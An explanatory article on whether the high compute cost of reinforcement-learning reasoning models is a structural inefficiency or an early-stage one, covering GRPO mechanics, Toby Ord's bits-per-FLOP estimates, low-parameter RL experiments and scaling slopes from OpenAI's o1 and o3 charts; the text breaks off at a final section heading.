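# Is the Compute Cost of Frontier Reasoning Models a Fundamental Inefficiency or an Early Stage of Scaling?

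## What do reasoning models spend compute on, and what would count as inefficiency?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 popularized the idea in late 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had trained the model. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) observes that such models had become a standard part of new releases by July 2026.

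Reasoning models solve mathematics and programming problems that earlier language models could not, but they use a lot of compute, both in training and each time they answer a question. Some people who study AI take this as a sign of a lasting defect in how the models learn, while others think it is normal for a young method and that better algorithms and chips will bring the cost down. Comparing these views requires knowing where the compute goes and what each side means by "inefficient".

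### Tokens, FLOPs and chains of thought

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next tokens more likely, so every token contributes to the adjustment.

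Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token and running the model takes about 2. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOPs to write one token. A 200-token reply takes 40 trillion FLOPs, and a reply with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about fifty times as many.

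The intermediate steps a reasoning model writes are called a chain of thought. Because the model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, it can apply more computation to a harder problem by writing more tokens. But asking for longer chains helps only to a limited extent. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, models like the original GPT-4 gained less and less from thinking longer, and long chains became useful only with reinforcement learning.

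### One step of training by trial and error

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers give a pretrained model problems whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a coding task with tests. The reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, this way, with a small set of additional rewards for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

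The algorithm they used is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Take a competition problem whose answer is 204. The model writes eight separate attempts, known as rollouts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with 204. Say two attempts are right and six are wrong. The average reward of the group is 2/8, or 0.25, and GRPO subtracts this average from each attempt's own reward:

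- each successful attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- each failed attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The result is the attempt's advantage. The advantages cancel out over the group (2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25). The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the two successful attempts more probable and those of the six failures less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, here about 0.43, giving +1.73 and −0.58. Some later versions omit this division.

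GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a successful attempt contains a mistake that the model later corrected, GRPO makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Such misplaced credit averages out only over many problems. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward at each token. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

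Now suppose that all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. The model has written eight long attempts that contribute nothing to the update of its parameters. The same happens if all eight succeed. How often this occurs depends on the pass rate, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. About 10% of groups contain no success at a pass rate of 25%, compared with 92% at a pass rate of 1%.

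*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems the model almost never solves. In that study, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems at least once in 16 tries. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), which used groups of eight attempts at simulated household tasks, about 40% of the attempts in a training batch had an advantage of zero. These useless attempts also weakened the effect of the others, because the update averages over the whole batch. Both percentages depend on how well the problems match the model, so neither carries over to a frontier training run. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the same mechanism has a benefit, because it concentrates learning on problems at the edge of what the model can do.

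Two measures of success recur in this debate. The pass rate, or pass@1, is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@16. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@16 is almost 100%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to play chess and found that reinforcement learning kept raising pass@1, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model.

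### Three costs

Training by trial and error takes so much compute because it repeats this procedure on a great many problems. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, with a limit of 32,768 tokens each at first and 65,536 later. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the compute for such training into writing the attempts, updating the model and scoring. Scoring takes almost no compute when a simple program does it, but a noticeable share of the total when a second model judges the reasoning.

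This training initially used little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. But the coding company Cursor states in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled reinforcement learning twentyfold over its previous model, and that post-training (everything after pretraining) used more compute than pretraining the base model.

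Long reasoning uses compute each time someone runs the finished model, in addition to the compute used to train it. The philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* distinguishes "RL-scaling", which increases training compute, from "inference-scaling", which increases the compute used per answer. The first tends to lead to the second. As training raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, the model's answers also grew steadily longer without any instruction to lengthen them, so each one took more compute.

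Broad search means making many attempts at the same task at the time of use and choosing among them. R1-Zero's AIME score went from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled repeatedly and took the most common answer. In programming and formal mathematics, a checker can pick out a correct answer, so one success among a thousand attempts is enough. In other fields, somebody has to find the good answer. Commercial products now offer both kinds of extra effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family of July 2026 came with five or six effort settings per model, and Raschka notes that its "Ultra" setting divides the work among four subagents.

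A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it for every answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning phase of R1, which comes to one cent per answer over 100 million answers, or a tenth of a cent over a billion. The cost of a 10,000-token chain of thought can't be spread out this way, because the provider pays it each time the model generates one. Wasteful training may therefore hardly matter for a popular model, but wasteful reasoning matters however many answers the model gives.

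Training is only roughly a one-time cost, because developers replace their models often and each final training run follows many experiments and failures. Epoch AI found that final runs account for a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Developers can also shift costs between training and inference, for instance by training a smaller model on more data so that it is cheaper to run.

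### How to read the charts

Most evidence on this compute use comes from charts that plot score against compute. The compute axis is nearly always logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute, usually by ten. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last, even though the line looks like steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Ord, calls this pattern the typical signature of brute force, though it grants that refined methods sometimes show it too.

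Such a line can be too low or too shallow, and these faults have very different consequences. In an invented example, one method scores 20% with one unit of compute and gains 20 points with each tenfold increase. A second method is identical except that it wastes nine tenths of its compute. A third also starts at 20% but gains only 10 points with each tenfold increase.

| Score | Reference method | Tenfold handicap | Half the slope |
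|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 40% | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The handicap shifts the whole line sideways, so every score takes ten times as much compute, and a single tenfold improvement in software or chips removes the disadvantage permanently. With half the slope, the disadvantage grows with the score, from tenfold at 40% to a hundredfold at 60% and a thousandfold at 80%. A tenfold improvement still helps, but the disadvantage grows tenfold again over the next 20 points.

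Real curves are S-shaped because no score can exceed 100%, and they look straight only in the middle, roughly from 20% to 80%. They may also level off below 100%, at a ceiling that more compute does not raise. Khatri and colleagues fit curves that separate this ceiling from how quickly scores approach it. Shen and colleagues measure only the local slope, the fixed gain per tenfold increase in compute, because most of their runs stopped well before any ceiling was visible.

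Comparing models also requires results at overlapping levels of compute. In OpenAI's presented results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, o3 scored far higher than o1. But o3's low-compute version used more than ten times the inference compute of o1's low-compute version, and its high-compute version used more than a thousand times as much. Ord complained that the published data points made it hard to tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more compute.

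### Two hypotheses and four yardsticks

Inefficiency is structural if it persists as developers scale and refine the method, and early-stage if ordinary progress removes it. If it is structural, new training recipes would shift the curve of performance against compute to the left, but its slope would stay shallower than that of other ways to spend the same compute. Alternatively, the curve would flatten at a low ceiling that no new recipe raised. A hard limit on how much a model can learn from each attempt would have a similar effect. If the inefficiency is early-stage, the compute needed for a given result would fall year after year, and new recipes would also steepen the slope or raise the ceiling.

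A poor slope at one date is weak evidence of a fundamental inefficiency, because slopes can improve. Ord gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. The compute required still rises exponentially, but the exponent is half as large, which doubles the slope on a logarithmic chart. The trend over several generations of methods therefore matters more than the slope at any one time. Even an early-stage inefficiency may last for years. If costs fall fourfold per year, a thousandfold cost disadvantage takes five years to disappear.

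The debate is also muddled because people measure efficiency by at least four yardsticks, often without saying which one they have in mind.

Information per FLOP is how much a model can learn from a unit of training compute, while performance per FLOP is how much its score rises. Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a long attempt yields very few bits, which is a criticism of information per FLOP. Training can be low in information per FLOP and still high in performance per FLOP. R1-Zero, for example, learned from little more than right-or-wrong marks, yet it gained 62 points on the AIME through RL that used less than 4% as much compute as its pretraining.

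Customers care about dollars per solved task. If an attempt costs 50 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a solution costs $2 on average, plus the cost of recognizing it. Reviewers have begun to report similar figures. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the coding model Composer 2.5 as second in cost per task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. This measure depends partly on chip prices and profit margins, so it can improve without any change in the learning method.

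Cost relative to a human is the model's cost on a task divided by what a person would charge for it. Running the high-compute version of o3 cost about $3,000 on a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3, which is very inefficient by this measure. But $3,000 would be cheap for work that takes an expert a week. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the task, and it can't be calculated for problems that no person has solved, because they have no human price.

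## How much can a model learn from each unit of reinforcement learning compute?

Reinforcement learning appears to provide far less information per FLOP than pretraining. Ord estimated the gap in an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely items takes about 10 bits, because ten such questions can distinguish 1,024 items.

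### Three bits per token, one bit per attempt

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so each token of pretraining carries about 16 bits of information for an untrained model, and about 11 bits for a model that has learned only how common each token is. Once pretraining is well underway, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits of new information.

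In RLVR, marking an entire attempt right or wrong provides at most 1 bit of information. The first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord therefore assumes attempts of at least 10,000 tokens, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt uses about a million tokens, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token.

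Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives a ratio of 30,000 for the reasoning problems and 3 million for the long tasks. Ord's summary gives a rounder range of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

The gap is slightly wider per FLOP than per token, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write each attempt as well as train on it. As a rule of thumb, writing a token takes 2 FLOPs per parameter and training on it takes 6, so each token uses 8 FLOPs per parameter in reinforcement learning and 6 in pretraining. For a model with 100 billion parameters, pretraining then offers about 5 bits per trillion FLOPs. A reinforcement learning attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 8,000 trillion FLOPs and yields at most 1 bit, so pretraining offers at least about 40,000 times as many bits per FLOP. This estimate doesn't include the lower efficiency of chips when they generate text one token at a time.

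The AI company Thinking Machines had published a similar argument a few days earlier in *LoRA Without Regret*. It estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning when attempts run to thousands of tokens. It also calculates that R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides that much in under 2 million tokens, roughly the text of fifteen novels.

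### Why a large update can't carry more than the mark

One might object that each update changes billions of parameters, which seems to involve far more than one bit. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) gives a short proof that it doesn't. The model writes its attempt without access to the right answer, so the attempt contains no information about that answer that the model lacked. The training program then computes the update from the attempt and the mark. A computation can't add information about the answer that was missing from its inputs, so the mark is the only source of it. If g is the update, S the right answer, τ the attempt and r the mark, then

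I(g; S) ≤ H(r | τ) ≤ 1 bit,

where I(g; S) is the information that the update carries about the answer, and H(r | τ) is the uncertainty about the mark for someone who has read the attempt. The attempt determines which parameters can move and in what proportions, while the mark decides whether to push them one way or the other.

Several attempts at the same problem usually yield less than one bit of information each. If the problem has a single right answer, attempts that give the same answer get the same mark. If eight attempts give eight different answers, either one is right or none is. That allows only nine outcomes, so the eight attempts yield at most log2(9), or about 3.2 bits, in total.

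The proof assumes that the model receives no outside information except the mark. This is true when a model solves a mathematics problem without tools. An agent that runs code also reads error messages and test results, which can contain much more than one bit of information, although training with a simple pass/fail reward uses that information poorly.

### How firm the estimate is

Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits. A model may not learn all the information in the training signal, and this could be a bigger problem in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage capacity (about 10^12 parameters at 32 bits each) by the size of its training data (about 10^13 tokens). The result, about 3 bits of storage per token, matches the estimate of 3 bits of information per token.

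This check is probably too generous, because a model can't use every bit of its memory to store what it learns. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained small models to memorize random sequences and found a capacity of about 4 bits per parameter when they trained all the parameters. If the same held for GPT-4, it could store only about 0.4 bits per token of training data. Pretraining's advantage over reinforcement learning with 10,000-token attempts would then fall from a factor of 30,000 to about 4,000. This extrapolation is rough, since the model measured had only 2.2 million parameters, but the gap is large under both estimates.

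Ord also notes that graded scores could convey more than one bit per attempt, though perhaps only a few more usable bits. Bits also differ in value, because knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use to anyone. Ord concedes that for such reasons the argument may "carry a lot less weight" than it first appears.

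### How the pass rate changes the count

One bit per attempt is the best case. The actual amount depends on the pass rate, because an outcome that the model could have predicted carries little information. This adds a second factor to the calculation:

bits per FLOP = attempts per FLOP × bits per attempt.

Long attempts reduce the first factor and extreme pass rates reduce the second.

Take a question with a one-token answer, and let p be the model's probability of giving the right one. In supervised learning, the model sees the correct answer, called a label. An event with probability p carries −log2(p) bits when it happens, so the label teaches more the less likely the model thought it. In reinforcement learning, the model gives its own answer and finds out only whether it was right. The average information in that mark is

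H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, a success and a failure each carry 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit, the same as for the label. At p = 0.01, the label carries 6.64 bits. A success also carries 6.64 bits, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so successes add 0.066 bits to the average. The other 99 attempts fail, and each failure carries only 0.0145 bits because it was expected, so failures add 0.014. The average is therefore about 0.08 bits per attempt.

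| Pass rate | Bits from a label | Bits from a pass/fail mark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.011 | 870 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |

The last row describes an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, as the scaling laws of pretraining suggest, a model that learned by trial and error alone would spend most of its training at the low pass rates in the lower rows of the table. This is a good reason to pretrain first. Ord's ratio of 30,000 applies only to problems that the model solves about half the time. For attempts of 10,000 tokens at a pass rate of 1%, the ratio is about 370,000.

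On average, the mark can't contain more information than the label, because anyone who has the label can work out the mark for any answer. Above a pass rate of one half, the formulas still seem to favor reinforcement learning. At p = 0.9, for example, they give 0.15 bits for the label and 0.47 for the mark. But the figure for the label covers only the case where the model's most likely answer is right, while the figure for the mark is an average that includes the rare and surprising failures.

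H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, and the mechanics of GRPO favor the same pass rate. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three other quantities that peak there. The first is the chance that a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, which GRPO needs to produce an update. For groups of eight, this chance is 99% at a pass rate of 50% and 57% at a pass rate of 10%. The second is the number of success-failure pairs that the algorithm can contrast, which is 16 when four of eight attempts succeed and 7 when only one does. The third is the sum of the squared advantages, which is proportional to the number of pairs.

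Zhu and colleagues used this to speed up training. Their program moved the pass rate toward 50% by restarting the model partway through a successful attempt when most attempts at a problem failed, and partway through a failed attempt when most succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a model with 14 billion parameters reached the ordinary method's best score 2.01 times as fast, and one with 32 billion parameters did so 1.55 times as fast. Part of the speedup came from not having to generate the reused text. In a smaller test on mathematics problems, measured in training steps, the program made training 1.13 times as fast when it only helped with hard problems and 1.92 times as fast when it also made easy problems harder. This fits the formula, in which a pass rate of 7/8 is as uninformative as one of 1/8.

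These gains are small compared with a handicap in the tens of thousands. Better control of the pass rate can bring each attempt closer to providing one bit of information, but no higher. It also conflicts with the need for reliability. Ord notes that many practical uses require success rates above 99%, where each attempt again provides less than 0.1 bits.

### Why few bits might be enough

R1-Zero made a large gain on the AIME from at most 660 kilobytes of feedback, which would be hard to explain if the amount of information were all that mattered. Reinforcement learning can also produce visible gains within ten training steps, which pretraining can't. Defenders of reinforcement learning argue that its feedback is more relevant, because each reward depends on whether the model achieved the goal. Pretraining provides far more bits, but most of them concern the wording of a particular document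 and are noise with respect to the goal. A small signal with little noise can therefore improve a particular skill faster than a large one that is mostly noise.

Some of these defenders add that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a target for every token. This is evidence against measuring how much a model can learn by counting targets, but it is consistent with the one-bit limit. The model wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information is which ones passed the check. *sft v rl* shows that if an attempt succeeds with probability α, a correct example from an expert carries log2(1/α) bits. Finding one by trial and error takes about 1/α attempts, so the information per attempt is again at most about one bit.

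Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, make a similar argument about signal and noise and test it. Over many attempts, features of the text that contribute to success correlate with high rewards, while irrelevant features appear equally often in successes and failures, so their effects cancel out. In supervised training, the model learns from a written solution without failed attempts to compare it with, so it has to learn the irrelevant details along with the useful ones. Morris and colleagues inferred that when training can change very little in the model, reinforcement learning should still work but supervised training should not.

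They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained a short list of numbers v1, v2 and so on. These numbers alter each weight matrix W of the network as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v1P1 + v2P2 + …)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from a standard factorization of W that keeps its strongest directions, and the P matrices are random and fixed. All layers can share the same few numbers. Thirteen such numbers, stored at 16 bits each, take 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

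The training problems were the 7,500 set aside for training in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO with four attempts per problem and went through the problems three times. For supervised training, the model learned from written solutions. The team tried several learning rates at each size and averaged the results over three runs.

| Training | 13 parameters | 120 parameters |
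|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91% | 95% |
| Supervised training | 83% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76%, so with 13 parameters, reinforcement learning added 15 points and supervised training added 7. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning run's roughly 90,000 attempts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 trained parameters take up only 208 bits. For this model and task, the improvement required much less information than pass/fail marks provide, so the information limit of reinforcement learning wasn't the obstacle.

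The comparison with supervised training is less controlled. The model didn't write the solutions used in supervised training, so the two methods differed in the source of the text as well as in the objective. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

### How much the base model already knew

The baseline is also in doubt. Elsewhere in their results, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from another team's evaluation. Their own 76% may reflect different prompts or scoring. The review *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, which calls the experiments "interesting but incomplete", also puts the model's starting score at around 88%. Measured from 88%, training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning added about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised training of the same number of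 parameters made the model worse. A 3-point gain on an easy benchmark is much weaker evidence that a model can learn to reason through a 26-byte update.

Such baseline differences can easily arise with Qwen models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 base models scored much lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, when the prompt used the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on one of these models came from adapting to the format.

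Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen models had seen some of the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1. On a benchmark released later, neither model completed any problems this way. Even random rewards improved the Qwen model's score on MATH-500. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, while correct rewards raised the model above its earlier limit. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's problem-solving, but on familiar benchmarks it may also help the model retrieve what it has memorized.

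Morris and colleagues' results on other models fit this explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they hardly improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed for GSM8K and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

Results on harder tests are mixed. When Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harder problems, updating only 196 parameters produced 87% of the average gain from full training across six benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, updating the same number produced only about 29% of the average gain. Full training raised that model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13% to 40%, while updating 196 parameters raised it only to 20%. All of these tests were in mathematics.

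A weaker version of the claim has broader support. Thinking Machines used a Llama model because Qwen's pretraining makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They trained low-rank adapters (small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen model) on mathematics problems. Training the smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. The run supplied at most 320,000 bits of information, which the adapter could easily hold.

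Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, extended the test to science, programming and instruction following. They trained models with reinforcement learning, then tried to reproduce the gains in the original models by adding one vector, the same for every input, to the output of each selected layer. On most tasks, this recovered more than 85% of the gain. The vectors worked much less well for imitating models that had undergone another kind of training and differed more from the original.

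All this suggests that reinforcement learning usually makes a small, precise change to a model that is already close to the goal. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise reports that models stay close to their starting point in reinforcement learning and move much further in supervised training. Small changes to the parameters can still have large effects on behavior, so a small change doesn't by itself limit what a model can gain.

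### Where one bit per attempt is too little

Tan and colleagues directly tested what happens when a model can't find the answer. They trained the same adapter on a small Qwen model with either supervised examples or GRPO. Both methods reached 100% on the task of reading entries from fictional personnel records. The training examples also contained some hidden random codes that the model couldn't work out from the prompt.

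Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of the information in the eight-digit codes, while GRPO stored none in either case. The model never guessed an eight-digit code correctly, so it never got a reward for one. Even when a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the training set, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 guesses were right, which was too few for GRPO to store the code. Supervised training stored most of a two-digit code after only four appearances.

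The pass-rate formula explains both outcomes. The chance of guessing a specific eight-digit number is about one in 100 million, so nearly every guess fails and provides almost no information, while a single label would contain the full 26 bits. This may not matter for skills the model mostly has. In the same study, the model started at 77% accuracy on three-digit addition, and both methods raised it to about 94%, even though supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples and GRPO only about 57.

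How much a frontier model learns from reinforcement learning compute therefore depends on whether its tasks resemble the additions or the codes. Developers don't need reinforcement learning to teach arbitrary facts, because pretraining or a database can supply them. But a hard problem may require an idea that the model almost never has on its own, and then trial and error again produces too few successes to learn from. Developers reduce this shortage by first training the model on examples of the required behavior until its attempts succeed often enough. This moves part of the compute into other stages of training.

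### Whether fewer bits mean narrower learning

Ord also suggests that reinforcement learning can get good results from little information because it trades breadth for depth. DeepMind's early agents became far better than people at individual Atari games, but learning one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers a very wide range of subjects, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had many abilities that their developers hadn't planned. Ord predicts that unplanned abilities will become rarer as reinforcement learning grows, and that progress on the benchmarks developers train for will be a weaker sign of progress on other tasks.

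*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows this kind of narrowness on a small scale. Pang and Wang gave a Qwen model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked it for two inputs that produce a given output. After reinforcement learning, the model scored about 90% on new functions of the same kind. Its score stayed above 80% when it was asked for three to six inputs, but fell to 6% on functions that change the length of the string. In familiar cases, the model usually worked backward from the output step by step. In most of the harder tests, it did so less than half the time and often tried one string after another until it ran out of tokens.

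But the shortage of bits doesn't seem to be the main cause. Pang and Wang trained a second model on an equal mix of these tasks and simpler ones in which every output has exactly one input. This model also learned only from checks of its final answers, and its accuracy on the familiar tasks was about the same. Yet it worked backward almost twice as often on the harder tests and scored much higher there, especially on the functions that change the length. So the choice of training problems affected how far the skill carried over, even with the same kind of feedback. The breadth of what models learn in pretraining may come as much from the variety of the text as from the bits per token. If so, a wider range of reinforcement learning tasks would help too.

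### Whether a shortage of information explains a poor slope

In a later essay on scaling, Ord argued that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance much less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, and linked this to the shortage of information. A comment on the essay pointed out that the shortage can explain the difference only if it gets worse as training proceeds. A constant disadvantage, even a 10,000-fold one, would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

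Ord accepted that the explanation didn't quite fit and proposed a way the handicap does grow during training. R1-Zero's attempts lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 training steps, roughly one token per step. Each attempt still received only a single score, so the information per token kept falling.

If attempts start short and grow by one token per step, they average 500 tokens over the first 1,000 steps, for a total of 500,000 tokens multiplied by the number of attempts per step. Over the first 10,000 steps, they average 5,000 tokens, and the total is 50 million multiplied by the same number. Ten times as many steps therefore take a hundred times as much compute. If performance rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half of what it would be with attempts of constant length.

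A factor of two is substantial but smaller than the difference in slope that Ord estimated, so other causes would have to account for the rest. One possible cause is that marks carry less information as the pass rate approaches 100%, which harder problems can correct. Another is that a model trained repeatedly on a limited set of problems learns things that don't help on the benchmark. More and better problems can correct this.

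Developers can also partly control the growth in length by limiting the length of attempts or rewarding shorter ones, although the model needs some of the extra tokens to solve harder problems. This is harder for tasks that inherently take longer, such as month-long software projects. If the only feedback is whether the whole project succeeded, information per FLOP will keep falling as developers move to longer projects, however well they choose the difficulty.

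## Does reinforcement learning scale worse than longer thinking or more pretraining?

In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics exam, about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute did. Two charts show o1's pass@1 on the exam, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. Ord used these charts to estimate how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning models, and concluded that it would soon become too expensive to scale.

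### The slopes on OpenAI's charts

Both compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them. Ord judged in October 2025 that each axis covers a hundredfold range. A month later, Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a revised version of the essay, reproduced a 2025 copy of the charts on which OpenAI had marked relative compute. The marks confirm the range. Within it, o1's score rose

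- from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, or 30 points per tenfold increase
- from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

At the second rate, 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 80% takes about 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,000. Ord treats this slope as exactly half the slope for inference and gets four tenfold increases, a factor of 10,000. Under that assumption, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by k² has the same effect as multiplying inference compute by k, so 10,000 times more training matches 100 times more thinking, and ten times more training matches about three times more thinking.

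A training chart from the launch of o3 shows a similar result. On another version of the AIME, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which implies that raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 7,000 times as much compute.

The slope for inference also appears in other results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from 20% to 80% on a mock AIME with about 100 times more tokens, and several OpenAI models followed roughly the same slope on ARC-AGI. Ord notes that other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different, often worse, slope.

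Ord also checked the rule by comparing how many tokens models needed to reach the same score. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's results, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on software bugs and graduate-level science questions. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much GPT-5 received, so this comparison can't test the rule.

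The return to reinforcement learning compute alone may be smaller than Ord's estimate. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, part of its 33-point gain came from extra inference compute. And o3 probably benefited from better methods and training problems as well as more compute.

### From 10,000 to a million

Ord's most striking figure is that reinforcement learning would have to grow a million times to produce an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This estimate combines three ratios:

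1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute.
2. About 1,000 times more inference compute gives the same improvement as 100 times more training compute. Ord takes this from a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson.
3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so the factor of 1,000 becomes 1,000², or 1,000,000.

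Ord calls the result an educated guess. It assumes that an exchange rate from before reasoning models existed also applies to them, and that the ratio of slopes on one mathematics competition applies to abilities in general. It also extends a straight line over six tenfold increases, while OpenAI's longest training curve covers four.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions because the slope determines the exponent. The table holds Ord's second ratio fixed and varies only the slope of reinforcement learning.

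| Slope relative to inference | Training that matches 100× inference | Training that matches 100× pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Ord's estimate) | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |
| 3/4 | about 460× | 10,000× |
| 1 | 100× | 1,000× |

If better methods doubled the slope, the million-fold requirement would therefore fall to a thousandfold.

Ord illustrates a million-fold increase with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs. xAI would have to replace each GPU with five data centers of 200,000 GPUs each, and the training run would use five years of the world's electricity production. No company could do this. A thousandfold increase would also be enormous, but it could become feasible if computing capacity keeps growing.

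### How much of the early gain came from longer answers

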